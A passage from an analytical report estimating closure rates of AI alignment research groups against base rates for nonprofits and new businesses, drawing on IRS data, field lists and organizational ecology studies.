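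In 2019, Hager and a colleague, Brudney, used web searches and phone calls to check on 1,354 charities that were in the same sample and had answered a survey in 2003. Only 773 were still active under the same tax number. The other 43% had gone in 16 years, which is 3.4% a year, more than double the rate from the tax list.

The IRS list can include charities that have closed, because the IRS removes a charity only after three years without a return, and one that nobody runs can stay on the list if someone keeps filing for it. A search by hand can miss a charity that is still operating. In 176 cases, the searchers could not find even a general email address, though some of these charities had filed recent tax returns.

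A charity can also appear to have closed when it has only changed its tax number. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager found a Californian ballet company that had reported its termination in 2009. A similar company at the same address, with three of the five former board members, had filed its first return in 2010. They also found several parent-teacher associations that had dissolved to avoid paying dues to a national body and restarted almost immediately as independent groups. An international professional association had closed in Michigan and moved its operations abroad.

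Of the very largest nonprofits that disappeared from the list, most of those Nonprofit Quarterly checked had changed form. Oxford University Press's American charity, which had net assets of about $93 million, left the list when it became a company belonging to the university. The Jamie and Steve Tisch Foundation ended when its founders divorced, and each of them then had their own foundation.

If a charity's income falls and it switches from a full return to the e-Postcard, it disappears from any database of full returns even though it is still open. If a charity forgets to file for a year and then starts again, a careless count will record a closure and a new charity. Harrison and Oxley found that leaving out e-Postcard filers and ignoring missed returns both bias the measured exit rate, and their own estimate of 1% to 2% allows for both problems.

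The three-year delay before removal has little effect on the national closure rate. In a sector growing by 3% a year, counting each closure three years late lowers the rate by less than a tenth. But the delay can hide almost all closures among young organizations, since a charity that closes at age one may stay on the list until age four. It also makes organizations look older at closure than they were. Nonprofit Quarterly found that more organizations dropped off the list at age nine than at any other age, but many of those had probably stopped work at six or seven.

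Some organizations never appear on the list. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager cite research that found nearly a third of the nonprofits registered with the state of Indiana had not registered with the IRS. If groups that close quickly are less likely to register, the federal figures will understate the risk of closing in the first years, as registers of new businesses do.

### The 2011 purge and the charities of 2007

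Lecy and Van Holm found that 5.3% of nonprofits founded in 1992 had closed by 1995, while 24.3% of those founded in 2007 had closed by 2010. The annual closure rate for young nonprofits rose from about 1.8% to about 8.9%, not far below the rate for new businesses. The study asked whether the sector was becoming too crowded to keep growing, and these figures seem to suggest that it was.

An obvious possible explanation is that the IRS removed a huge number of nonprofits from its list in 2011. Before 2006, it had no power to revoke an organization's tax exemption for failing to file, and organizations with income of $25,000 or less did not have to file. A small club that broke up in 1998 could therefore stay on the list indefinitely. A 2006 law required nearly all exempt organizations except religious ones to file something every year. Any that missed three years in a row would lose their exemption,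 and the IRS made the first removals in June 2011.

The purge distorted the figures for that year. Nonprofit Quarterly calculated that 154,214 of the organizations it removed would already have qualified for removal in December 2004, had the law existed. About 445,000 organizations left the list between that month and September 2014, and this backlog was about a third of them. If the list averaged 1.5 million organizations, the exit rate over the period was about 3% a year with the backlog and 2% without it.

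But the purge cannot explain what happened to the charities of 2007. Lecy and Van Holm stopped counting in 2010, before the IRS removed any charities from the master list. They also counted charities in a database of tax returns, and removal from the list would not have deleted returns already filed.

The same law could still have affected the figures in another way, because it created the e-Postcard, which small charities began to file in 2008. A charity born in 2007 might have filed a full return in its first year and switched to the e-Postcard as soon as it could. At about the end of the period, the IRS also raised the income below which a charity could use the e-Postcard from $25,000 to $50,000. Either change would have removed charities that were still operating from the database. The charities born in 1992 could not use the e-Postcard in their first three years.

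Some of the extra losses may have been real, because the 2007 charities started just before a severe recession. Hernandez Ortiz and Hager think the recession shows in their own sample, where exits "accelerate again" between 2009 and 2011. But exits rose only from an average of 42 a year in 2006–2008 to 44 a year in 2009–2011. All the charities in that sample were at least nine years old by then, and new ones may have suffered more. Still, a fivefold rise among new charities is hard to believe when exits among older ones rose so little.

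The nonprofits of 2005 that Pollak studied went through the same recession at almost the same age, and the purge had already removed the inactive ones by the time Pollak counted. They left at a rate of 4.4% a year over ten years, so 64% were still active in 2015. At 8.9% a year, only 39% would have been active. The 2007 figure is therefore probably too high to use as a base rate, although young charities seem to leave the list at a higher rate than the sector as a whole.

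### Think tanks, research institutes and other close comparisons

Think tanks and research charities are a better comparison for alignment groups than food banks are. National figures don't separate such groups well, but the type of work seems to matter less than one might expect. Nonprofit Quarterly sorted the organizations that disappeared from the IRS list by field and found that most fields lost organizations roughly in proportion to their share of the list. The exceptions were human services organizations, which disappeared at a rate 28% higher than expected, and religious ones, which disappeared at about half the expected rate, possibly because most religious organizations don't have to file and so can't be removed for failing to. These figures don't suggest that research or advocacy charities are unusually likely to close. However, the comparison is rough because nearly half of the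 organizations on the list, mostly small ones, had no field recorded.

Lu and colleagues cite local research on closures. In Los Angeles County, about 14% of human services nonprofits disbanded between 2002 and 2011, or about 1.7% a year. Around Montreal, 7.6% of cooperatives and other "social economy" organizations dissolved between 2007 and 2012, or about 1.6% a year. Both rates are close to the national average, even though human services is one of the fields where nonprofits close most often.

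University institutes are harder to study because many are not separate legal entities. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a count of charities would have shown no change. Something similar happens when a large charity takes control of a small one and files a single set of accounts for both. To calculate a closure rate for institutes, a researcher would have to start from old university directories and check by hand whether each institute still exists.

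The best evidence on young charities is still the 1986 study by Singh and colleagues, which found a first-year hazard of 5.2%. It counted closures in a small, well-defined population, so tax rules distort its figures much less than the national ones. The study is old, and social services are very different from alignment research, but its figures are consistent with later ones. Pollak's 4.4% a year counts exits of every kind over ten years, so it is probably somewhat higher than a rate for closures alone would be.

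### The rates side by side

The table gives all of these figures as yearly rates. Where a source reports only the share lost over several years, the table uses the constant hazard that would produce the same loss.

| Source | Population | What counts as leaving | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and Oxley | American nonprofits, long panel | Leaves the tax records, allowing for missed returns | 1–2% |
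| Harrison and Laincz | American public charities, 1989–2000 | Leaves the tax return data | 2.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | American public charities, 2005–2015 | Misses three returns and loses its exemption for good | 0.7% |
| Henson | American nonprofits, 1998–2003 | Recorded as failed | 0.3% |
| Hager and colleagues | 229 charities in Minneapolis-St Paul, 14 years | Closes outright | 1.4% |
| Hager and colleagues | The same charities | Leaves the panel for any reason | 2.7% |
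| Hernandez Ortiz and Hager | 2,993 American charities, 2000–2020 | Drops off the IRS master list | 1.4% |
| Lecy and Van Holm | Nonprofits in 313 metropolitan areas, 2004–2006 | Leaves the database of full tax returns | 5% |
| Lecy and Van Holm | Nonprofits born in 1992, first three years | Leaves the database of full tax returns | 1.8% |
| Lecy and Van Holm | Nonprofits born in 2007, first three years | Leaves the database of full tax returns | 8.9% |
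| *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* | Nonprofits with tax-exempt status from 2005, first ten years | No longer active on the IRS master list | 4.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Voluntary social service organizations | Closes | 5.2% in year 1, 2.7% in year 10 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | American businesses new in 2013, first five years | Establishment stops operating | 12.7% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | The same businesses, next five years | Establishment stops operating | 7.3% |

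A reasonable starting estimate is that 1% to 2% of established nonprofits close each year. Several methods give rates in this range, and the figures well outside it have plausible explanations. Counting mergers and other exits raises the top of the range to about 3%. The same estimates can be used for established think tanks and research institutes, but with less confidence.

A nonprofit in its first five years seems to have about a 2% to 5% chance of closing each year. The lower end comes from the charities of 1992 and the upper end from Singh and colleagues. The chance is probably near the top of that range or above it for a young charity that pays several salaries from one or two grants, because the national figures include many volunteer groups that need very little money to survive.

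Between 9% and 13% of AIM's charities closed each year in their first two years. They are a separate case because AIM encourages weak ones to close, but they show that charities can close almost as often as businesses when the people in charge decide they should.

An average of 12% to 15% of new businesses close each year over their first five years, with research and software companies at the upper end. The rate is highest in the first year, at 20% to 25%, and falls to about 7% a year in the sixth through tenth years. Venture-backed startups may close at different rates, so this range is only a rough guide for an alignment company that has investors.

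## How often alignment groups have closed

About 1% of the alignment groups on the most complete public list with closing dates have closed each year. That is close to the rate for established nonprofits and far below the rate for new businesses. The 1% figure is probably too low, because a list made in 2025 will miss some groups that closed earlier. Among groups on a list from 2022, 2% to 3% closed each year through 2026, or about 5% if changes of mission count as closures. Each of these rates is based on only two to four closures or mission changes, so none is precise.

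### The closures on McAleese's list

McAleese's 2025 list gives the year each technical group started and, if it has ended, the year it closed. Three groups are listed as closed, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI); the NYU Alignment Research Group, which Sam Bowman led; and MIRI, whose turn away from research McAleese treats as a closure.

The list has 70 rows, but Apart Research appears twice, so there are 69 groups. Each group adds one organization-year for every year from its start to its closure, or to 2025 if it is still open. A group that started in 2022 and is still open adds three, and FHI adds 19. The total is 277 organization-years, or 280 with Apart Research counted twice. Three closures in 277 organization-years is a rate of 1.1% a year.

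With only three closures, the true rate could be well above or below this figure. If groups close independently and at a steady rate, the number of closures follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing three or more closures would be 2.5% if the true rate were 0.2% a year, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 3.2%. The 95% interval is therefore 0.2% to 3.2% a year.

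Errors in the founding years matter much less. McAleese dates MIRI from 2000, although it turned to AI risk only in 2005. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague is dated from 2023, but McAleese's own 2022 list already included it. Correcting both dates takes four years off the total and leaves the rate at 1.1%.

The groups' ages matter more. The median group was three years old in 2025, and 53 of the 69 were under five, but the five oldest entries supply 30% of the organization-years. A single average therefore mixes young groups with a few much older ones. The table splits the organization-years by group age and shows how many closures to expect at the rates for nonprofits (2% to 5% a year for the first five years, then 1% to 2%) and for businesses (about 13%, then 7%, then 5%).

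| Age of the group | Organization-years | Closures on the list | Expected at nonprofit rates | Expected at business rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 192 | 1 | 4–10 | 24 |
| Years six to ten | 52 | 0 | 0.5–1 | 4 |
| After ten years | 33 | 2 | 0.3–0.7 | 2 |
| All ages | 277 | 3 | 5–11 | 30 |

Three closures is fewer than expected at either nonprofit or business closure rates. If alignment groups closed at the low end of the nonprofit range, the chance of three or fewer closures would be about 31%, so the low count could easily be chance. The probability would be about 0.4% at the high end of that range and essentially zero at business rates.

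If the list is reliable, alignment groups close about as often as the longer-lasting kind of nonprofit, but there are good reasons to doubt the list.

### Signs that closures are missing

In most populations, young organizations close more often than old ones. On McAleese's list, older groups closed more often, at 2.4% a year compared with 0.5% for groups in their first five years. With only three closures, this could be chance. If age made no difference, a split this lopsided would happen about 22% of the time. We would also expect this pattern if short-lived groups had been forgotten before McAleese started looking.

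The dates of the closures also suggest that the list may miss earlier ones. Before 2024, the groups on the list had operated for a total of about 216 organization-years without a closure. If each group had a 2% chance of closing each year, the chance of that would be about 1%. Perhaps 2024 was a bad year after a long run of good ones, but it was also the year just before McAleese compiled the list, when closures would have been easiest to remember.

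University labs, teams inside large AI companies and government bodies account for about half of the organization-years. A professor's lab usually lasts as long as the professor stays, and losing a grant would not close Google DeepMind. The other 134 organization-years belong mainly to independent nonprofits and startups, the groups that funders worry about. FHI and the NYU group were both part of universities, so the only ending among the independent groups is MIRI's, and MIRI is still open. None of the independent groups has therefore closed, compared with the two to six closures expected at nonprofit rates.

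All of the groups may have survived. Funding for AI safety grew quickly in these years, and many of the groups were so new that they may still have been spending their first grants. But the list would also show no closures if it had missed them.

Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described 24 groups and research agendas that were active in August 2022. Eighteen of them are on McAleese's list of technical groups from three years later, and six are not. One of the six was a summer project, and another, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is on McAleese's separate list of non-technical groups. A third is the independent researcher John Wentworth, who still works on alignment.

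The remaining three are Encultured AI, Ought and Team Shard. Encultured AI has moved into another business, and it is unclear whether the other two still exist as research groups. McAleese's 2022 list included Encultured AI, but the next version dropped it without giving it a closing year. The endings McAleese did record were those of well-known groups, so people would have noticed them.

McAleese's list of non-technical groups has the same gap. It has no column for closures, and it omits the Center for AI Policy, which stopped most of its work in June 2025. AI Safety Support and Arkose are on neither list, although both published closure notices. Neither did alignment research, so leaving them off the technical list was reasonable, but a funder who checked that list for signs of trouble in the wider field would miss them.

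How many closures would McAleese have to have missed for the true rate to be 5%? Suppose x groups are missing and each lasted two years. The missing groups add closures to the top of the fraction and organization-years to the bottom:

(3 + x) / (277 + 2x) = 0.05

The answer is about 12. Three missing closures would be enough to bring the rate to 2%, and 31 would bring it to 10%.

Twelve forgotten groups would be a lot compared with the 66 active groups on the list, but that number is not absurd, because small, short-lived groups leave little trace. Thirty-one is much harder to believe, because it would mean almost one forgotten group for every two active ones, in a field whose members write about it often.

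McAleese also missed groups that are still open, which makes the closure rate too high. One reader of the 2025 list thought it lacked dozens of organizations that did at least some safety work. Another suggested that the current count of researchers might be too low by 50% to 100%, because McAleese had revised past estimates upward. If the list is missing 35 open groups with an average age of three years, including them adds 105 organization-years and lowers the rate to 0.8%.

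These two kinds of omission may not cancel out. An active group can ask McAleese to add it, as a few did in the comments, but a closed group seldom has anyone left to make the request.

### A dataset with a wider definition

In July 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use, posted a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Fourteen of the events, at ten organizations, are closures or changes of direction, and only three of those are closures.

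One of the three closures is FHI, a university institute. Another is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The third is the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed in November 2022 along with the crypto exchange that funded it. None of the three was an independent research group, so they can't be used to estimate how often such groups close.

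The other 11 events are changes of direction. MIRI made three of them, in 2013, 2018 and 2024. In 2013 it moved from public outreach to mathematical research, and in 2024 it did roughly the reverse. Open Philanthropy made two, one in 2024 and one in 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganized its giving into 13 funds. OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization, are also on the list. The changes varied widely in how much they mattered to alignment research.

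The dataset cannot be used to calculate a closure rate, because its organizations include governments, donors and AI companies, and nobody has worked out how many years each was at risk of closing. Its author also warns that the number of events recorded for a year reflects how thoroughly that year was researched. The dataset is not an independent check on McAleese, since its author took many of the newer organizations from McAleese's list.

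McAleese and the LessWrong dataset both cover the field's history, but FHI's closure is the only one that appears in both. Both also include MIRI's change of mission. Only McAleese includes the NYU group, and only the LessWrong dataset includes Superalignment.

The dataset is more informative about growth than about closures. It lists 24 organizations that started in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven that started in 2025. From 2024 to mid-2026, it records 31 starts and eight closures or changes of direction. When a field adds groups this quickly, their average age stays low, and most have not had time to fail. If the groups that started in 2024 close at the usual rates for young organizations, the number of closures will rise over the next few years even if conditions in the field do not worsen.

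### Following a 2022 list forward

The best protection against survivorship bias is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on theirs, and in August 2022 they could not have known which of the 24 groups would last.

The table shows what had become of each one by March 2026. It relies mainly on McAleese's list and the 25 March 2026 version of AISafety.com's map of the field.

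| Outcome | Groups on the 2022 list |
|---|---|
| Active (16) | Aligned AI, Alignment Research Center, Anthropic, Steven Byrnes, Center for AI Safety, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Center on Long-Term Risk, Conjecture, DeepMind, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's lab, FAR.AI, Jacob Steinhardt's lab, OpenAI, Redwood Research, John Wentworth, Truthful AI |
| Active, but moved (1) | David Krueger's lab, from Cambridge to the Mila institute in Montreal |
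| Closed (2) | FHI, Sam Bowman's group at NYU |
| Changed mission (2) | MIRI, Encultured AI |
| Unclear (2) | Ought, Team Shard |
| Never an organization (1) | A summer project on overseeing AI reasoning |

There is more recent evidence of activity for some of the active groups. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Sitemap* (2026) shows that the Center for AI Safety was still publishing after the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk changed its executive director in January 2025 and then set out to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. For several smaller groups, being listed on the map is the main evidence that they are still working.

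Whether the NYU group has closed is a judgment call. McAleese lists it as closing in 2024, but the map still showed it as active in 2026. The table counts it as closed because a map's maintainers can easily forget to remove a closed group, while McAleese must have had some reason to enter a closing year.

Encultured AI is a clearer case. When Thomas and Eli described it in 2022, it had about three people working on a video game. The team worried that many AI systems could cause a disaster by failing to coordinate. According to Foresight Institute's profile of the company's chief executive, *Andrew Critch*, Encultured now does business as HealthcareAgents. A company register would show it operating continuously, but a funder looking for alignment research would find a different business.

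Ought had about ten employees in 2022 and studied how to supervise an AI system's reasoning step by step. It built Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers. The map still shows Ought as a research lab, while McAleese leaves it out. Team Shard was an informal group of four to six people, and such a group can break up without a formal closure.

Excluding the summer project leaves 23 groups, which add up to about 78 organization-years from August 2022 to March 2026. The two closures give a rate of 2.6% a year (95% interval 0.3% to 9%). Counting MIRI and Encultured AI as well makes four endings and a rate of 5.4% a year (95% interval 1.5% to 14%). The exact date of Encultured AI's change is uncertain, so the calculation uses the middle of the period. If Ought and Team Shard have also stopped their original work, there are six endings and the rate is about 8.5% a year.

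If these groups had closed at the same rate as new businesses, about eight would have closed, and the chance of two or fewer closures would be only about 1%. So even without hindsight, the alignment groups that people knew about in 2022 have closed less often than new businesses do.

The result depends on how broadly one defines a group's mission. Redwood Research worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and on training models to withstand hostile inputs. It now works mostly on AI control, keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to cause harm. Conjecture moved from interpretability to designing systems whose reasoning people can follow.

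The Alignment Research Center's project on testing whether language models could gain power for themselves became METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, while the center continued its theoretical work. All three still do alignment research, so the table counts them as active. A funder who had backed a particular line of work might count them as three more endings. That would bring the total to seven, or about 10% a year, excluding the two unclear cases.

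Checking what happened to the groups on an old list does not completely remove survivorship bias. Thomas and Eli wrote that they knew little about academic research and had included only a few academics. Their list has 18 of the 39 groups that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier. Since they missed about half of the groups that lasted, they probably missed at least half of those that didn't, because a group that was about to fail would tend to be smaller and less well known.

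A list from 2022 also cannot cover the many groups that started later. McAleese lists 15 technical groups that started in 2024, and ten of them appear on the AISafety.com map of March 2026. The other five include the startups Virtue AI, Guide Labs and Tilde. The map's maintainers may have chosen not to cover such businesses, since they also left out Lakera, an AI security company that started in 2021. Even if all 15 groups were still open, that would show little, because only about one would be expected to close within two years at nonprofit rates, and four or five at business rates.

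### Endings in 2026

The number of alignment groups that closed in 2026 depends heavily on what counts as a group. Early in the year OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. The team had existed since September 2024, and its leader became the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, which is a broader task than alignment research.

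OpenAI has therefore ended two teams with "alignment" in their names in about two years. The company and much of the work continued in both cases. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 recent publications by OpenAI's safety researchers, including work on monitoring how models reason and on training them not to scheme. OpenAI's entry on the 2022 list is active if it refers to the company. If it instead refers to the team of about 30 alignment researchers that Thomas and Eli counted there, that team arguably ended with Superalignment, which would make the closure rate for the 2022 list 3.9%.

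The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that builds forecasting tools, is going into maintenance mode because its leader has taken a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. The leader had felt held back by a lack of computing power and was worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI will keep three projects running with basic upkeep and wind down two others that had already stopped working. QURI is not an alignment group, so it does not belong in the count, but an alignment group could easily end the same way, with no debts and no announcement of closure, because its leader left for a better opportunity.

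It can be hard to tell that a group has stopped working if its website stays up. AI Safety Support announced an indefinite pause in its work (*Shutting down AI Safety Support*), but the AISafety.com map listed it in 2026 as the host of a list of links.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 does not count here, because the fund did no research.

### How unusual the turnover is

| What counts as an ending | List | Endings | Rate per year | 95% interval |
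|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, leaving out MIRI | McAleese's | 2 | 0.7% | 0.1–2.6% |
| Closure, as McAleese marked it | McAleese's | 3 | 1.1% | 0.2–3.2% |
| Closure | 2022 list | 2 | 2.6% | 0.3–9% |
| Closure, with OpenAI's team | 2022 list | 3 | 3.9% | 0.8–11% |
| Closure or change of mission | 2022 list | 4 | 5.4% | 1.5–14% |
| The same, with the two unclear groups | 2022 list | 6 | 8.5% | 3–18% |

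The two lists share most of their endings, so the rows rely on largely the same few events and do not independently confirm one another. The intervals account for chance but not for groups missing from the lists.

If we count only closures, alignment groups seem to close about as often as other young, donor-funded organizations. The 2022 list is smaller than McAleese's but less open to hindsight bias, and its closure rate of 2.6% a year is within the 2% to 5% range for young nonprofits. Both lists missed some small groups, so the true rate could well be 4% or 5%, which is still within that range.

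Some evidence supports the opposite worry, that too few groups close. AIM's charities close at 9% to 13% a year in their first two years, while McAleese's list records no closures among independent groups. But the list is least reliable for those groups, so it is not good evidence that weak projects are surviving.

Changes of mission are harder to judge because they have no good base rate. The 13% for new businesses excludes them, so it is not a fair comparison for the 5.4%.

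The *AI Startup Survival Tracker*, which follows 578 AI companies from the startup wave of 2023 to 2025, offers a rough comparison. It classes 51 of them (8.8%) as likely dead and 25 (4.3%) as having changed business or joined another company, a ratio of about two to one. The 2022 list of alignment groups has two groups in each category, and the LessWrong dataset has 3 closures and 11 changes of direction.

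Alignment groups may really be more likely to change course than to close. Their staff often care more about reducing the danger from AI than about any one way of doing it, and a nonprofit with savings can adopt a new plan more easily than a company whose customers want a particular product. But some of the difference comes from the method, because the LessWrong dataset covers mostly prominent organizations, whose changes of plan get written up, and counts MIRI three times.

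The two oldest groups on McAleese's list, MIRI and FHI, both stopped doing alignment research in 2024, apart from a remnant at MIRI. Both had done much to start the field. If each had an independent 2% chance of ending in a given year, the chance of both ending in a particular year would be 1 in 2,500.

That number overstates how surprising the coincidence was, because someone looking back over any field's history can find a coincidence that seems very unlikely. The two endings also had unrelated causes. Still, the coincidence helps explain why people felt the field was losing its institutions even though new groups outnumbered endings by about four to one at the time.

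### A register that would settle the question

The main obstacle to a better estimate is the lack of a record of alignment groups that failed early, rather than the small size of the field. McAleese's list already covers about 280 organization-years. Over that many, an annual closure rate of 2% would produce about 6 closures and a rate of 5% about 14. An analyst who concluded that the rate was 2% if there were seven or fewer closures, and 5% otherwise, would be wrong about 3% of the time if the true rate was 5% and about 20% of the time if it was 2%. A complete register of 70 groups would collect that much data in four years, and one of 140 groups would do so in two.

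The AISafety.com map is the closest thing to a register of alignment groups. It has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the current version. *Bryce Robertson's quick takes* describes a schedule for thorough checks of the site's listings, in addition to the changes its maintainers make whenever they hear of something. If the maintainers also saved a dated copy of the map each year, anyone could check which groups on an old copy had since closed, as with the 2022 list, but for many more groups.

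Even so, a map lists only groups that somebody has already noticed. Grant records are a better source, because a funder writes down a group's name before anyone knows whether it will last. A researcher could take every organization that received its first AI safety grant in 2021 or 2022 and check what happened to each. This would give about four years of history without waiting for new data. The result would apply only to groups that found a funder, but those are the groups whose survival matters most to funders.

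Automatic checks could identify some of the alignment groups that have closed. The startup tracker scores each company on seven public signals, including whether its website is up, how often it posts on its blog and whether it is hiring. But 389 of its 578 companies (67%) end up in "Watchlist", a category between healthy and dead. There are few enough alignment groups for one person to email all of them every year, and a short reply would settle most of the doubtful cases.

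The register would need to record when each group started and when it was added, so that researchers could exclude the years before tracking began. It should list closures, mergers, moves and changes of mission separately, with a date and source for each. It should also separate independent groups from university labs and company teams, so that closure rates no longer combine three-person nonprofits with Google DeepMind.

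## Why young and small organizations close more often

Young organizations could close more often than old ones for two reasons. Being new may itself be dangerous, because a new organization has to solve problems that an old one solved long ago. In that case, help in the first few years would save some groups for good. Alternatively, weak organizations may close first, so the survivors have a lower closure rate even though none of them has improved. Early help would then mostly delay closures. The studies suggest that both happen, but they don't show how much of the risk comes from each.

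### Why being new could be dangerous

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the term "liability of newness" in 1965 and gave four reasons for it:

1. People in a new organization have to learn jobs that nobody there can teach them. When an old charity replaces its accountant, the new one inherits the files and some colleagues who understand them.
2. Deciding who does what takes time, and it causes mistakes and arguments along the way.
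3. The staff are often strangers, with no particular reason yet to trust each other.
4. A new organization has no regular customers or supporters, and must win them from organizations that do.

Learning jobs, dividing up work and building trust are internal problems, which a funder might help with by providing management training. Finding supporters depends on outsiders, so a group that nobody has heard of needs introductions.

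*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) summarizes an argument about selection that Michael Hannan and John Freeman added in 1984. They argued that customers, donors and regulators prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do both, an organization has to work in much the same way from month to month. That gets easier with age, as routines settle and outsiders learn what to expect. The same routines make an old organization hard to change, so in this theory rigidity is a side effect of the reliability and accountability that help organizations survive.

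The argument may fit alignment research less well than banking. Funders of exploratory research want honest accounts, but probably don't want a group to do the same thing every year.

### Age or size?

Most new organizations are small, so young organizations may close more often because of their size rather than their age. Suppose small charities close at 6% a year and large ones at 2%, whatever their age. If 80% of young charities are small but only 30% of old ones are, young charities will close at 5.2% a year and old ones at 3.2%, even though age has no effect.

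There are good reasons to expect small organizations to close more often, whatever their age. Singh and Lumsden list several that Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster proposed in 1986. Small organizations find it harder to raise capital, and paperwork for several levels of government takes up more of their time. They also struggle to compete for staff because they can't offer long-term security or a career ladder. When someone resigns from a typical alignment group of five, the group loses a fifth of its staff and perhaps the only person who knows how to write a grant application.

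In a 1983 study of labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspapers, Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Hannan found that young organizations were more likely to close even after the analysis accounted for size. Yang and Aldrich note that many later studies of other populations of organizations found the same. Singh and Lumsden also found strong support, with few exceptions, for the "liability of smallness", the idea that small organizations are more likely to close.

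Neither result shows how much a small group would benefit from growing. Organizations in trouble often shed staff before they close, so a study that measures size in the final year will find that small organizations close more often even if being small does no harm. Funders also give more money to groups they think well of, and those groups can then hire more people, so size may partly reflect how good a group already was.

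### Tests on businesses and charities

To test the effect of newness, Yang and Aldrich analyzed 1,030 of the American ventures in their survey, counting each one's age from the month its founders first acted on their idea and following it until 2011. About half the ventures ended during the study. The risk of ending was highest at the start and fell steadily, as Stinchcombe's argument implies. It was 3.1% a month at the start and 1.5% by month 40, or about 31% and 17% a year. (The paper also gives the peak as 2.6% a month, which doesn't match the 3.1%.)

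They then compared what the founders had at the start with what the founders did afterwards. Few of the starting conditions made a detectable difference. Ten years of work in the same industry was associated with a 20% lower hazard of closing, but general management experience, earlier startups and having worked with a cofounder before did not help. Money invested in the first year seemed to help, but once the analysis included money invested later, only the later money mattered.

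Several later steps were associated with a lower hazard of closing: 46% lower for signing an agreement about who owned what, 38% for joining a trade association, and 32% for retaining an accountant. Ventures with at least one full-time founder had a 25% lower hazard, but that advantage largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for which steps ventures had completed. Full-time founders seem to have done better because they completed more steps.

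These results don't prove that the steps themselves helped ventures survive. The study counts a step only from the month in which the founders took it, so long-lived ventures don't look better organized merely because they had more time to hire a lawyer. The analysis also adjusts for whether a venture was covering its costs, which was associated with a 65% lower hazard of closing. But it can't adjust for things that founders know and no survey records. A founder who has just had an encouraging talk with a big customer is more likely to pay an accountant and also more likely to still be in business next year, even if the accountant contributes little to the venture's survival.

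The ventures were also very unlike alignment groups. The median founder had invested only about $700 after a year, and more than half the ventures had a single owner.

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied a closer match, voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. They asked whether young organizations die from internal problems or because outsiders do not yet recognize them. Death rates were lower among organizations that had a community directory listing, a charity registration number or a larger board at founding. Most internal changes were unrelated to death rates. The exception was a change of chief executive, which was associated with a lower rate.

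This fits Stinchcombe's point about supporters better than his other three points. It differs from the results for American businesses, where internal steps such as signing an ownership agreement seemed to matter a good deal. One possible reason is that Singh and colleagues studied changes to existing organizations, whereas the business founders were setting up arrangements for the first time. Another is that donors, unlike a shop's customers, usually can't judge what their money buys because they don't see the charity's work, so they have to rely on signs that other people trust it.

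Alignment groups have their own versions of these signs, such as a university affiliation, a well-known adviser or a grant from a respected funder. But a directory listing by itself probably did not keep many charities open. Organizations that applied for one may have been better run, and those founded with large boards may have started with more supporters.

A 2002 study by Susan Chambré and Naomi Fatt, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, gives similar evidence about charities. Of the 162 organizations they studied, all founded in response to AIDS, 54% were still operating in mid-2002. Many of the organizations had inexperienced leaders and bitter personal conflicts. These problems held them back but seldom caused them to close. Those that closed did so mainly because they could not raise enough money.

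Closures blamed on money are hard to interpret because money usually runs out after other things have gone wrong. If donors leave after two years of feuding and missed deadlines, the group closes for lack of funds, even though the feud started its decline.

In 2004 Hager and colleagues reported that older charities in the Minneapolis-St Paul panel were less likely to close, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they added size, funding and other factors. Without those factors, the risk of closure fell by 6.4% for each year of a charity's age, so a charity ten years older than another would have about half the risk. Age may only have been a proxy for the other factors, or the study may have been too small to tell, since the analysis had only 31 closures. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for every factor in such a model, so 31 closures are enough for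 about three factors.

### The honeymoon

Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found in 1990 that the risk of closing for firms registered in Munich started low, rose to a peak and then declined. They called this a "liability of adolescence". The usual explanation is that a new organization starts with some money and goodwill, and the risk rises when these run out. Until then, its founders and backers have little reason to give up and little evidence to judge it by.

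Yang and Aldrich think the apparent honeymoon, an early period when few ventures close, arises at least partly because registers omit ventures that collapse before registering. They found no honeymoon in their own sample, which followed ventures from an earlier stage.

Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, also tried to track firms from an early stage and got the opposite result. The study dates each of 533 firms, founded by graduates of an MBA program in the western United States, from the first step its founders took, such as forming a team or writing a business plan. Firms less than two years old disappeared at about half the rate of firms aged two to eighteen.

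The honeymoon period may be less safe than this sample suggests. Ruef's data came from a survey that 43% of the founders answered, and people who dropped a venture after four months may not have bothered to report it. The exits also include firms that another company bought. Few companies are ready for sale in their first year, so counting sales makes the early period look safer by comparison.

The honeymoon doesn't seem to end only because the starting money runs out, since the pattern was almost unchanged when Ruef accounted for the founders' own savings and their early outside funding. Ruef suggests that trust and motivation may run down as well as cash. Another possibility is that weak ideas survive at first because they haven't yet been tested. On average, the firms took nearly a year to announce or sell their first product.

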